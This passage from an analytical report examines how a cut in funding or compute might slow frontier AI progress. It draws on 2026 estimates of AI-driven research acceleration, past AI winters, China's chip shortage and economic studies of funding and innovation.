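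Faster progress has also made the forecast dates look too late. METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours, would take about five more doublings. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach it around autumn 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown would delay only harder milestones.

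### Adding researchers to the model

The model so far leaves out research staff, which Whitfill and colleagues add in an appendix as a second input to algorithmic progress. They give labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33. OpenAI's staff has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. With these figures, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Two years of halved compute growth would delay later milestones by just under 11 months instead of 12.

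This change is small relative to labour's weight for two reasons. Training compute raises the time horizon directly, regardless of who or what discovers new methods, and staff numbers grow far more slowly than compute, so they contribute little to the overall growth rate. Labs would probably also hire more slowly in a contraction, which would bring the loss back towards 50%.

Slower compute growth would matter less if AI systems also did research. Suppose compute quadruples every year and research labour, human and AI combined, grows tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold. The tenfold figure is invented for illustration. In the same equation, halving compute growth then slows progress by about 28%, and two years of slower growth cause a delay of under seven months. Progress would still be about 12% faster than with human researchers alone and compute quadrupling every year. The equation assumes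 that extra labour can always make up for missing experiments, which may not be true when the experiments are large training runs.

### How much AI research AI can do

In their main model, Whitfill and colleagues assume there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more hardware. They chose this assumption because it is plausible and simplifies the mathematics, but they accept that the model would become inaccurate if such a process began. Evidence from 2026 already casts some doubt on the assumption.

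The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

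In the compute-only model, progress doubles in speed only if the growth rate of compute doubles too, for instance from fourfold to sixteenfold a year. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

But the estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

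In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) guesses that if AI has doubled the speed of progress, it must have sped up researchers about ten times. Progress comes from training compute as well as better methods, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's guess is above that range. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

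The same reasoning shows why compute still matters. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Tadepalli argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. When that extra compute is counted, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls below half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict it, because experiments are a separate use of compute.

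Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how a contraction would affect a lab that relies heavily on AI researchers. If the lab had half its planned research compute and the same amount of labour, its software would improve at 73% of the planned pace. To make up the difference, it would need about 1.8 times as much effective labour.

A better model might help researchers get more from the same chips. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight working hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task suits this question well because a faster training script gets more training out of the same hardware. But the study was a pilot on a single task with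 a clear measure of success, and AI might speed up many other parts of a research programme less.

Claims based on the amount of code need even more caution. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that this increase implies researchers are more than twice as productive, but only if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with the calculation.

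AI is also much weaker at some parts of research than others. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at grading philosophical arguments. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, and less well for choices such as which research direction to pursue. If human judgement about what to try next becomes the bottleneck, faster coding will help less and less.

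Coordination may be another limit. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results could hold back even millions of automated researchers.

AI systems that do research also need chips, so a compute shortage could reduce research labour as well as experiments. Labs could protect some of that labour by taking compute from their other research. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), so a lab in that position could double the share this way.

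### Getting more from the same chips

Algorithmic progress would continue through a contraction, though estimates of its speed vary widely. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods make training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 37.

Much of that progress may depend on scale, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips might not be able to keep raising its effective compute 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, many of the measured gains may come from a handful of changes that help large training runs more than small ones, and much of the rest may come from better data. A lab that stopped building larger models would miss some of the gains from those changes.

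*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed to develop the more demanding ones doubled every year. If growth in a lab's experimental compute slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, the lab would just keep up with that requirement. If its compute stopped growing, it would fall behind. Even so, Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic innovation dramatically.

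The price of running a model at a given level of performance is also falling, usually by more than 3.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

A tenfold fall in cost means that companies can match a score some model has already reached at a tenth of the earlier cost, not that the best models become ten times better on the same chips. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Companies also often train small, cheap models on the output of large ones, so fewer large models today could mean slower price falls later.

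As AI of a given ability takes less compute to run, the same chips can run more AI researchers, which makes it harder to slow automated research by limiting chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew only 2.6-fold.

### Moving compute to protect training

A lab that can't get more chips can change how it uses the ones it has. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said on the podcast Invest Like the Best (*Krishna Rao*, 2026) that the company moves chips between developing models, helping its own staff and serving customers.

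A lab would gain little time by moving compute from customers to research. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers. Suppose a lab uses a third of its compute for customers and the rest for research. If it shut down every product and moved that compute to research, its research compute would rise by half. A lab whose compute quadruples every year would get the same increase in about three and a half months without doing this.

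A lab that moved much of its computing power from customers to research would lose a lot of revenue. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute took up 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If a third of that spending went to serving customers, each dollar of it supported about five dollars of revenue. A lab could first take computing power from free users and its least profitable products, but any large shift would cut its income just when investors had become less willing to replace it. It could also drive customers to rivals.

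Experiments are a bigger source of compute for training. In one version of their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of research compute. A lab with 100 units of research compute would then use 10 for training and 90 for experiments. If its total stopped growing, it could still quadruple training compute to 40 units in the first year by cutting experiments to 60. It couldn't do so again in the second year, because that would take 160 units. At that rate of growth, training would use all 100 units after about 20 months, leaving none for experiments.

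A lab that cut experiments to protect its next training run would find fewer new methods for later models. With λ/β at 0.95, growth in experimental compute matters almost as much in the long run as growth in training compute. The lab would also have fewer small trials for judging whether a large, expensive training run was likely to work.

If smaller developers failed or cut back, the leading labs could also keep growing by renting some of the chips those developers no longer used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Going from 20% to 80% of a fixed world supply would quadruple their compute, about as much as OpenAI's grew in each of 2024 and 2025.

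## What happened when AI research lost funding or chips before?

If money and compute set the pace of AI research, the research should have slowed whenever either ran short. Four episodes let us roughly check this. Historians call the first two, in the 1970s and the late 1980s, AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell. The third was the technology downturn of 2022 and 2023. The fourth began in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and is ongoing.

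As with a market crash, it matters in each case whether research had already stalled when the shortage began.

### The 1970s: the Lighthill report and DARPA

British AI research depended mostly on one public body, the Science Research Council, and two groups, at Edinburgh and Sussex. In 1972 the council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician with no background in AI, to review the field. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) concluded that no part of the field had yet had the major impact its researchers had promised. The government then stopped supporting AI research at most British universities.

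By the early 1970s, before it hired Lighthill, the council was worried that British AI research wasn't delivering the promised results, according to the Royal Society (2025). The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) and writes that the council commissioned Lighthill's report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Even so, Lighthill's criticisms have a reputation as a major cause of the slowdown that followed, as Jon Agar notes in *What is science for?* (2020).

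The American cut was milder. Most US funding for AI came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had given a few universities large sums with few conditions. A 1969 law, the Mansfield Amendment, limited military funding to research with a direct and apparent military use. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much", but the agency wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. After Lighthill's report, an American panel asked similar questions and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots.

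American researchers had also promised too much before they lost any money. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation in much less than 25 years. Researchers then found that many of the problems they had chosen belonged to a class that no known method could solve quickly as the problems grew. Technology's Stories, a history site, places the broken promises before DARPA's cuts.

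The field as a whole kept growing. The AI special interest group of the main American association for computer scientists had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Haigh argues that the cuts hurt most at a few famous laboratories, whose researchers later wrote the memoirs of the period. Technical progress may still have slowed, since membership measures only interest, but the figures show that researchers weren't leaving in large numbers.

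Speech recognition is a useful case because its funding stopped and restarted on known dates. In 1971 DARPA began spending $3 million a year on programs that could understand continuous speech, and the manager of this work hoped to fund it for a second five years. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came close to meeting the original goals and may have exceeded them. But researchers disagreed about how to judge the tests, and DARPA ended the programme after five years. It didn't fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

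IBM kept working on the problem during that gap of about eight years. It hired James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach to speech at Carnegie Mellon while DARPA was funding the research there. At IBM they built a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. They later founded Dragon Systems, which launched a general-purpose product for continuous speech in 1997.

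Slow computers probably held them back more than DARPA's absence did. If the sentence took four seconds to say, the IBM program was about 900 times too slow. If computers double in speed every two years, closing that gap takes nearly 20 years, and the product appeared roughly 20 years later. The match is partly luck, because methods also improved and the 1997 product ran on a desktop machine. But the National Research Council reports that the Bakers began building it after realising, in late 1993, that desktop computers would soon be fast enough.

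### The late 1980s: Lisp machines and expert systems

Government money returned on a larger scale in 1983, when DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program. The agency planned to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and faster computers, with three military applications: an assistant for pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing air battles at sea. Private investors followed, and many backed expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from a human specialist's knowledge. Others backed Lisp machines, very expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

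The market for Lisp machines, which histories of the field often value at half a billion dollars, collapsed around 1987. Sun Microsystems and others had begun to sell cheaper general-purpose workstations that did the same work. A small change in knowledge or practice could also make an expert system useless. Contractors on the big military projects were missing their targets.

Federal funding didn't collapse with the market, at least not at first. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, run to 1988:

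| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Basic research only | 44.1 | 63.1 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
| DARPA's basic research | 21.6 | 34.1 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

Total funding grew by 60% in 1986, 2% in 1987 and 7% in 1988. DARPA cut its own funding for basic AI research by 18% in 1988, but other agencies made up the difference. Between 1991 and 1996, DARPA's information sciences budget, which paid for basic AI research among other things, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year.

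Companies kept using the AI systems they had bought. A 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were still in use. American AI-related patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though changes in patent rules explain part of the increase. Many successful AI programs became parts of larger software, where few people thought of them as AI.

This winter is therefore weak evidence that a loss of money stalls a technology that otherwise works. Customers left because a cheaper machine had appeared and expert systems were worse than their sellers had promised. Both causes came before the long decline in research budgets.

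### Neural networks in both winters

Today's AI models are neural networks, large sets of simple connected units that learn from examples. The founders of the leading early AI laboratories preferred hand-written symbols and rules, so neural networks were already out of favour when the first winter began. The researchers who kept working on them needed little money.

In 1974 Paul Werbos's doctoral thesis described how to train a network with several layers by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to find how much each connection contributed to it. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima published an influential image-recognition network in 1980. Geoffrey Hinton began his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1972, the year the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's report, and later left for the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain. In 1986 he and two other researchers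 made backpropagation widely known. During the second winter, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, a corporate laboratory, trained a network to read handwritten digits.

The revival came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students entered a network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. It made errors on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Its main ideas were decades old, but the supply of data and compute had grown. The team trained it on 1.2 million labelled images, using two Nvidia graphics chips designed for video games.

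More AI funding in 1975 or 1988 would probably have brought about AlexNet only slightly sooner. A richer field might have collected the training images earlier, but much bigger markets determined how fast computer chips got cheaper, and gamers' purchases funded the development of the chips AlexNet used.

### The downturn of 2022 and 2023

The next funding shock (a sudden, large change in the money available for research or development) came from outside AI. The US central bank raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, and the Nasdaq Composite lost about a third of its value in 2022. Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up investment, counted $285 billion of venture funding worldwide in 2023, 38% less than the year before. Layoffs.fyi recorded about 165,000 job losses at technology companies in 2022 and 264,000 in 2023.

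AI start-ups raised about $50 billion in 2023, 9% more than in 2022, by Crunchbase's count. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts on 18 January 2023 and, five days later, a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in its financial year to January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next.

Companies mostly paid for their AI spending by moving money from other uses. Meta, for example, cut about 21,000 jobs and reduced its capital spending from $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, while buying more equipment for AI.

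Luck played a large part in it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, close to the bottom of the market, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. The company had already trained GPT-4, which it released the following March, so the downturn came too late to affect either. Higher interest rates had made investors less willing to wait years for profits. Loss-making start-ups in areas such as delivery and cryptocurrency had little new to show them, while AI start-ups could point to millions of new users.

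The companies with the most to lose from AI also had the most cash. Google earned most of its money from search, which a good chatbot might replace, and Microsoft saw a chance to take some of that business. Both could pay for their AI work without loans or venture capital. The cuts did more damage to other AI work, including that of some companies' ethics and safety teams.

So falling technology shares and mass layoffs can coincide with a surge in AI spending. But investors in 2022 were not disappointed with AI itself, whereas they would be in a crash caused by weak AI revenue. The sums were also much smaller, so one rich backer could do much more to protect a lab than in 2026. Microsoft's reported $10 billion would have covered less than seven months of Anthropic's compute bill at its early 2026 rate.

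### China's shortage of chips

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips for China in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* put the American advantage over China in AI compute at about nine to one. Two weeks later, the writer Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

Export controls explain only some of that gap, because Chinese companies also have less to spend. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, according to Brookings, an American think tank, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. DeepSeek is an exception, which makes it closer to a case of a compute shortage alone. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also runs a hedge fund, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans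 on advanced chips.

### How DeepSeek trained with slower chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had made the H800 for China, slowing the connections between chips to stay within the first American export limits. A large model has to be split across many chips, so slow connections leave them idle while they wait for data.

DeepSeek dealt with this in several ways. It used a design called mixture of experts, in which only the most relevant parts of a model work on each piece of text. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, so there was less data to store and move. And its engineers reserved part of each chip for communication, so the rest could keep calculating while data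 was in transit.

The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which briefly sent American technology shares down.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls on chips affect a country's whole AI industry more than individual training runs. A company can protect one run by taking chips from experiments and customers, so a single impressive model doesn't prove that the controls failed. RAND blamed slow enforcement for letting useful chips reach China, but still judged that the controls had substantially slowed Chinese progress.

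### How far behind China is in late 2026

Researchers usually state the gap between Chinese and American models as the number of months since American companies released a model of similar ability. In the most detailed recent measurement, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models using a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model with ability θ has a σ(θ − δ) chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty δ, where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

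On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On one public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. In DeepSeek's published results, V4 matched models that were only about two months old, but DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, but that percentage can't be converted into months and could hide a large difference on harder tasks.

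| Source | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Leading labs, November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

Epoch AI's average covers a period in which the controls became much stricter. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports a lower figure from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

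In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which looked comparable to Anthropic's Fable. Analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027 (Fortune, 2026). A week later, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% in tests of hacking skill, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A model can therefore be only a few months behind overall but much further behind in a particular dangerous capability.

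All these gaps look small given the difference in compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If the American lab's compute quadruples every year, it had the Chinese lab's current amount about 11 months ago. A Chinese lab with equally good methods and no outside help should be about that far behind, but most of the estimated gaps are shorter.

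One likely reason is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic got better at blocking it, and Chinese companies began to miss deadlines. Z.AI delayed a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

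A new American rule made the shortage worse from 19 November by restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Z.AI's delayed model may now slip into 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. A year at half its usual pace would put it six months behind schedule.

Larger companies expect delays too. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly over the following year and return to its previous pace in 2028. Ahmed (2026) reported a forecast that the gap could reach nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That is within the range Epoch AI has measured since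 2023, so even if the forecast comes true, the effect of the new rule will be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

The companies are already adapting. While its large model was late, Z.AI released a smaller one with 750 billion parameters, which it says matches models three or four times its size. The shortage also gives the Chinese government more reason to develop its own advanced chips faster, experts said in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026).

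### How well the past compares with a contraction now

Four cases are too few to average, and they are biased in different directions. Disappointing results helped cause the cuts in both AI winters, so comparing progress before and after makes the loss of money look more harmful than it was. The Chinese case probably makes a chip shortage look less harmful than it would be for the leading labs, because DeepSeek and Moonshot can learn from American models and published research. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down together, none of them would have a stronger model to learn from.

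None of the cases has a clean comparison group either. Britain cut AI funding more deeply than the United States did in the 1970s, but DARPA was changing its priorities in the same years, and researchers such as Hinton moved from one country to the other. American labs are a poor comparison for Chinese ones because the American labs have more revenue and capital as well as more chips.

AI research also takes far more money now. The US government spent $274 million on it in 1988, or around $750 million in 2026 prices. Anthropic spent about 12 times that on compute alone in the first half of 2026. Werbos could develop backpropagation as a student, and a few people could keep working on a neglected approach for decades on ordinary academic salaries. Nobody can train a frontier model on so little money, so a deep cut now would probably stop more of the work than earlier cuts did.

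Hardware progress might also slow more this time. In the earlier winters, offices, scientists and gamers kept buying computers, so chips kept improving regardless of AI budgets. Nvidia now gets most of its revenue from data centres. If AI companies stopped buying chips, they would withdraw much of the money that pays for the next generation.

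## What do studies of other industries show about funding and innovation?

Economists who study other industries mostly find that research falls when funding does. Most of the drop occurs at young firms that depend on investors' money, while established companies with their own income cut research much less and sometimes increase it. AI has had too few funding cuts for researchers to separate the effect of lost money from everything else that happened at the time. Other industries provide data on thousands of firms and millions of patents, and some studies have found ways to isolate the effect of funding.

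### Why a slump can raise research or cut it

A slump can make research cheaper. Suppose an engineer can spend a week either filling orders or improving a product, and the improvement would eventually earn the firm $8,000. In a boom, a week away from orders costs the firm $10,000 in lost profit, so the research isn't worth doing. In a slump, the same week costs only $6,000 because there are fewer orders, so the research becomes worthwhile.

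But the firm has to pay the engineer this month, and the $8,000 arrives years later. A firm can wait if it has savings or willing lenders, but otherwise it has to cut the research, even though the research has become a better bargain. Lenders are wary of research because a failed experiment, unlike a building, leaves them nothing to sell.

Across the whole economy, a shortage of cash seems to reduce innovation more than cheaper research increases it. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies going back to 1984 which find that innovation rises and falls with the economy. Cash may not be the only reason, since firms also hold back inventions that rivals could copy before customers can afford them. But one study in the review found that in recessions, companies listed on the stock market shift from work with a quick payoff towards more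 exploratory research.

A recession can also make research cheaper for an AI lab, because chips that no longer serve customers can run experiments. But the gain would be small. Anthropic's customers use less than a third of its compute, so if a recession cut their demand by a quarter, the spare chips would add at most an eighth to its research compute.

### The research boom of the 1990s

American high-tech companies greatly increased their research and development in the 1990s. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing innovation and growth*, concluded that a greater supply of finance could explain most of that boom. They studied listed companies in seven industries, including drugs, software and communications equipment, from 1990 to 2004.

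Their method starts from a prediction of how much a firm would spend if it could raise any amount it needed. In simplified form, the equation is:

r(t) = a × r(t−1) − b × r(t−1)² + c × cash(t) + d × shares(t) + other terms

Here r is R&D, cash is the firm's cash flow and shares is the money it raises by selling new shares, all divided by its total assets. The terms for last year's R&D allow for the firm's expectations, and in theory a and b are both close to 1. If the firm has no trouble raising money, this year's cash flow and share sales shouldn't help predict its R&D, so c and d should be near zero. Brown and colleagues found significant effects of both cash flow and share sales for young firms, but of neither for mature firms.

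Young firms could drive a national boom because they had become a large part of the industry. Brown and Petersen separately found that by 2000, companies new to the stock market did more than half of the R&D in five high-tech industries.

In *Equity Financing and Innovation*, Martinsson (2009) ran the same test on about 700 listed firms in Britain and nine other European countries from 1995 to 2004. At newly listed British firms, R&D rose and fell with share sales, as it had in the United States, but at newly listed Continental firms it followed cash flow. Continental firms' share sales fell from 70% of their assets at the peak of the boom to 9% in 2001, yet Martinsson found no significant link between those sales and the firms' R&D. So even among young firms, a collapse in share sales reduces R&D only if share sales were funding it.

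This evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment. A company that discovers a promising drug will probably both sell shares and spend more on research, and the equation only partly corrects for such cases. Both studies also left out firms whose total cash flow over the period was negative, which may exclude companies like the AI labs that lose the most money.

### What venture capitalists stop funding

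Start-ups too young for the stock market often rely on venture capital, which specialist funds provide in exchange for stakes in the firms. Howell and colleagues matched records of venture deals to 2.68 million American patents issued between 1976 and 2017. They compared patents that firms applied for during recessions with patents in the same field of technology that firms applied for in other months.

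In recessions, venture-backed firms' share of all patents fell slightly, from about 3.6% to 3.4%, a relative decline of 5.6%. The quality of early-stage start-ups' patents fell more. In normal times, these patents were about three times as likely as the average patent without venture backing to be among the 1% most cited by later patents. In recessions, they were only about twice as likely. Late-stage start-ups showed no decline in patent quality.

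Investors seem to have caused much of this. The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while late-stage deals barely changed. The entire early-stage drop was in deals with companies new to the investor, because funds saved their money for companies they already partly owned. Firms that patented in both good times and bad produced work of the same quality in each, so the decline came from a change in which firms were patenting. Start-ups that had raised money in the six months before a recession, and so still had cash, kept up the quality of their patents.

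A shortage of good ideas probably doesn't explain this pattern. If it did, biotechnology's share of venture deals should have risen in recessions, because demand for new medicines depends much less on the economy than demand for consumer goods, but it did not rise. A later version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces the pattern to start-up hubs, where funds turn in a downturn to less innovative firms that are closer to making a profit.

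Start-ups first funded in booms fail more often, but those that reach the stock market tend to be more valuable and innovative. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) covers 12,285 American start-ups that first raised money between 1985 and 2004, and ranks quarters by how many start-ups got their first funding. Start-ups from a quarter at the 75th percentile had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 20% at the 25th percentile. But if they went public, they were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed. Listed start-ups from busier quarters also had more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often.

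Busy quarters might be times when more risky ideas are around. To check this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. Buyout funds purchase established, profitable companies, so their fundraising should have little to do with new technology. But pension funds and university endowments tend to put more money into buyout and venture funds at the same time. The effects on failure and on value at listing were even larger in busy quarters that followed this extra money, which suggests that plentiful money makes investors choose riskier and more novel start-ups.

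Excluding start-ups from the dot-com years, 1998 to 2000, cuts the estimated effect on bankruptcy by more than half but leaves the effect on value at listing about the same. The patent comparison covers only the 11% of firms in the sample that listed.

In a separate theoretical paper, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain why a shortage of later funding hurts novel projects most. Suppose a start-up needs $5 million for a test with a one-in-five chance of success. If the test succeeds, another $20 million builds a business worth $80 million. An investor who pays in two stages expects to make:

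0.2 × (80 − 20) − 5 = $7 million

Now suppose there is only a one-in-three chance that anyone will have money for the second stage. The sum becomes:

⅓ × 0.2 × (80 − 20) − 5 = −$1 million

The investor turns down the start-up even though the idea is as good as before. If the investor provided all $25 million at the start, the start-up wouldn't risk running out of money, but the investor could no longer stop after a failed test and would expect to lose $9 million. A safer firm that will soon cover its own costs doesn't have this problem.

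A fall in share prices doesn't necessarily cause a slump in venture funding. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf) treats venture booms as related to the stock market and the business cycle, but distinct from them. Some of the money in a boom does little lasting good. *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market* (Bai, 2025) found that extra local venture money increased both hiring and staff turnover. Technical staff who joined start-ups in a boom advanced more slowly over the next two to five years. Losing such money might therefore slow progress less than one would expect from the amount lost.

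### Bank failures and inventors in the 1930s

In the Great Depression, almost a third of American banks suspended business and the economy shrank by 26%. Independent inventors filed 227,000 patents in the 1920s and 133,000 in the 1930s, while patents from firms rose from 156,000 to 172,000.

Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti (2022), in *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation*, tested whether lost finance caused some of this change. They compared counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with other counties in the same state. After 1929, independent patenting fell by 13% more in the counties with bank suspensions than in the others. The two groups had followed similar trends before the Depression, and the gap between them lasted for 70 years.

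Banks rarely lent to inventors directly. Most inventors relied on wealthy people nearby, whose fortunes suffered along with the local banks. Independent patenting also fell more where farmland lost more value, but it wasn't significantly related to local unemployment or retail sales. This suggests that losing backers hurt inventors more than losing customers did. However, the unemployment figures date from 1937, after the worst of the slump. The bank measure is also crude, because a county with one suspended bank counts the same as a county with dozens.

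In counties with bank suspensions, patents from new firms fell by 3.4%, while those from large existing firms rose by 6.4%. Much of that rise came from young and inexperienced inventors, the same kinds of people who had stopped patenting on their own. Babina and colleagues suggest that large firms hired some of them.

The lost patents were mostly the less important ones. Later patents cited the remaining patents more often, which roughly made up for the smaller number. In the county that includes Chicago, the number of patents fell by 29% in the 1930s, but total citations rose by 34%.

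The pattern was different for venture-backed firms, whose best work declined most in recessions. One possible reason is that the average independent inventor was less likely than a venture-backed start-up to produce an important patent, so independent inventors had more weak projects to lose. Because a count of patents doesn't reflect their importance, it can overstate or understate the damage.

In *Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation During the Great Depression?*, Nanda and Nicholas (2014) found that bank failures were associated with fewer and weaker patents among large firms that did their own R&D, particularly in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national effect was limited because many of these firms were in places with healthier banks or in industries that needed less capital.

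### The telecoms bust after 2000

In the late 1990s, telephone companies and new rivals borrowed heavily to lay optical fibre. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who collected traffic data, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. The Nasdaq Composite peaked in March 2000 and lost 78% of its value by October 2002. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom, a long-distance carrier that had falsified its accounts, went bankrupt that July.

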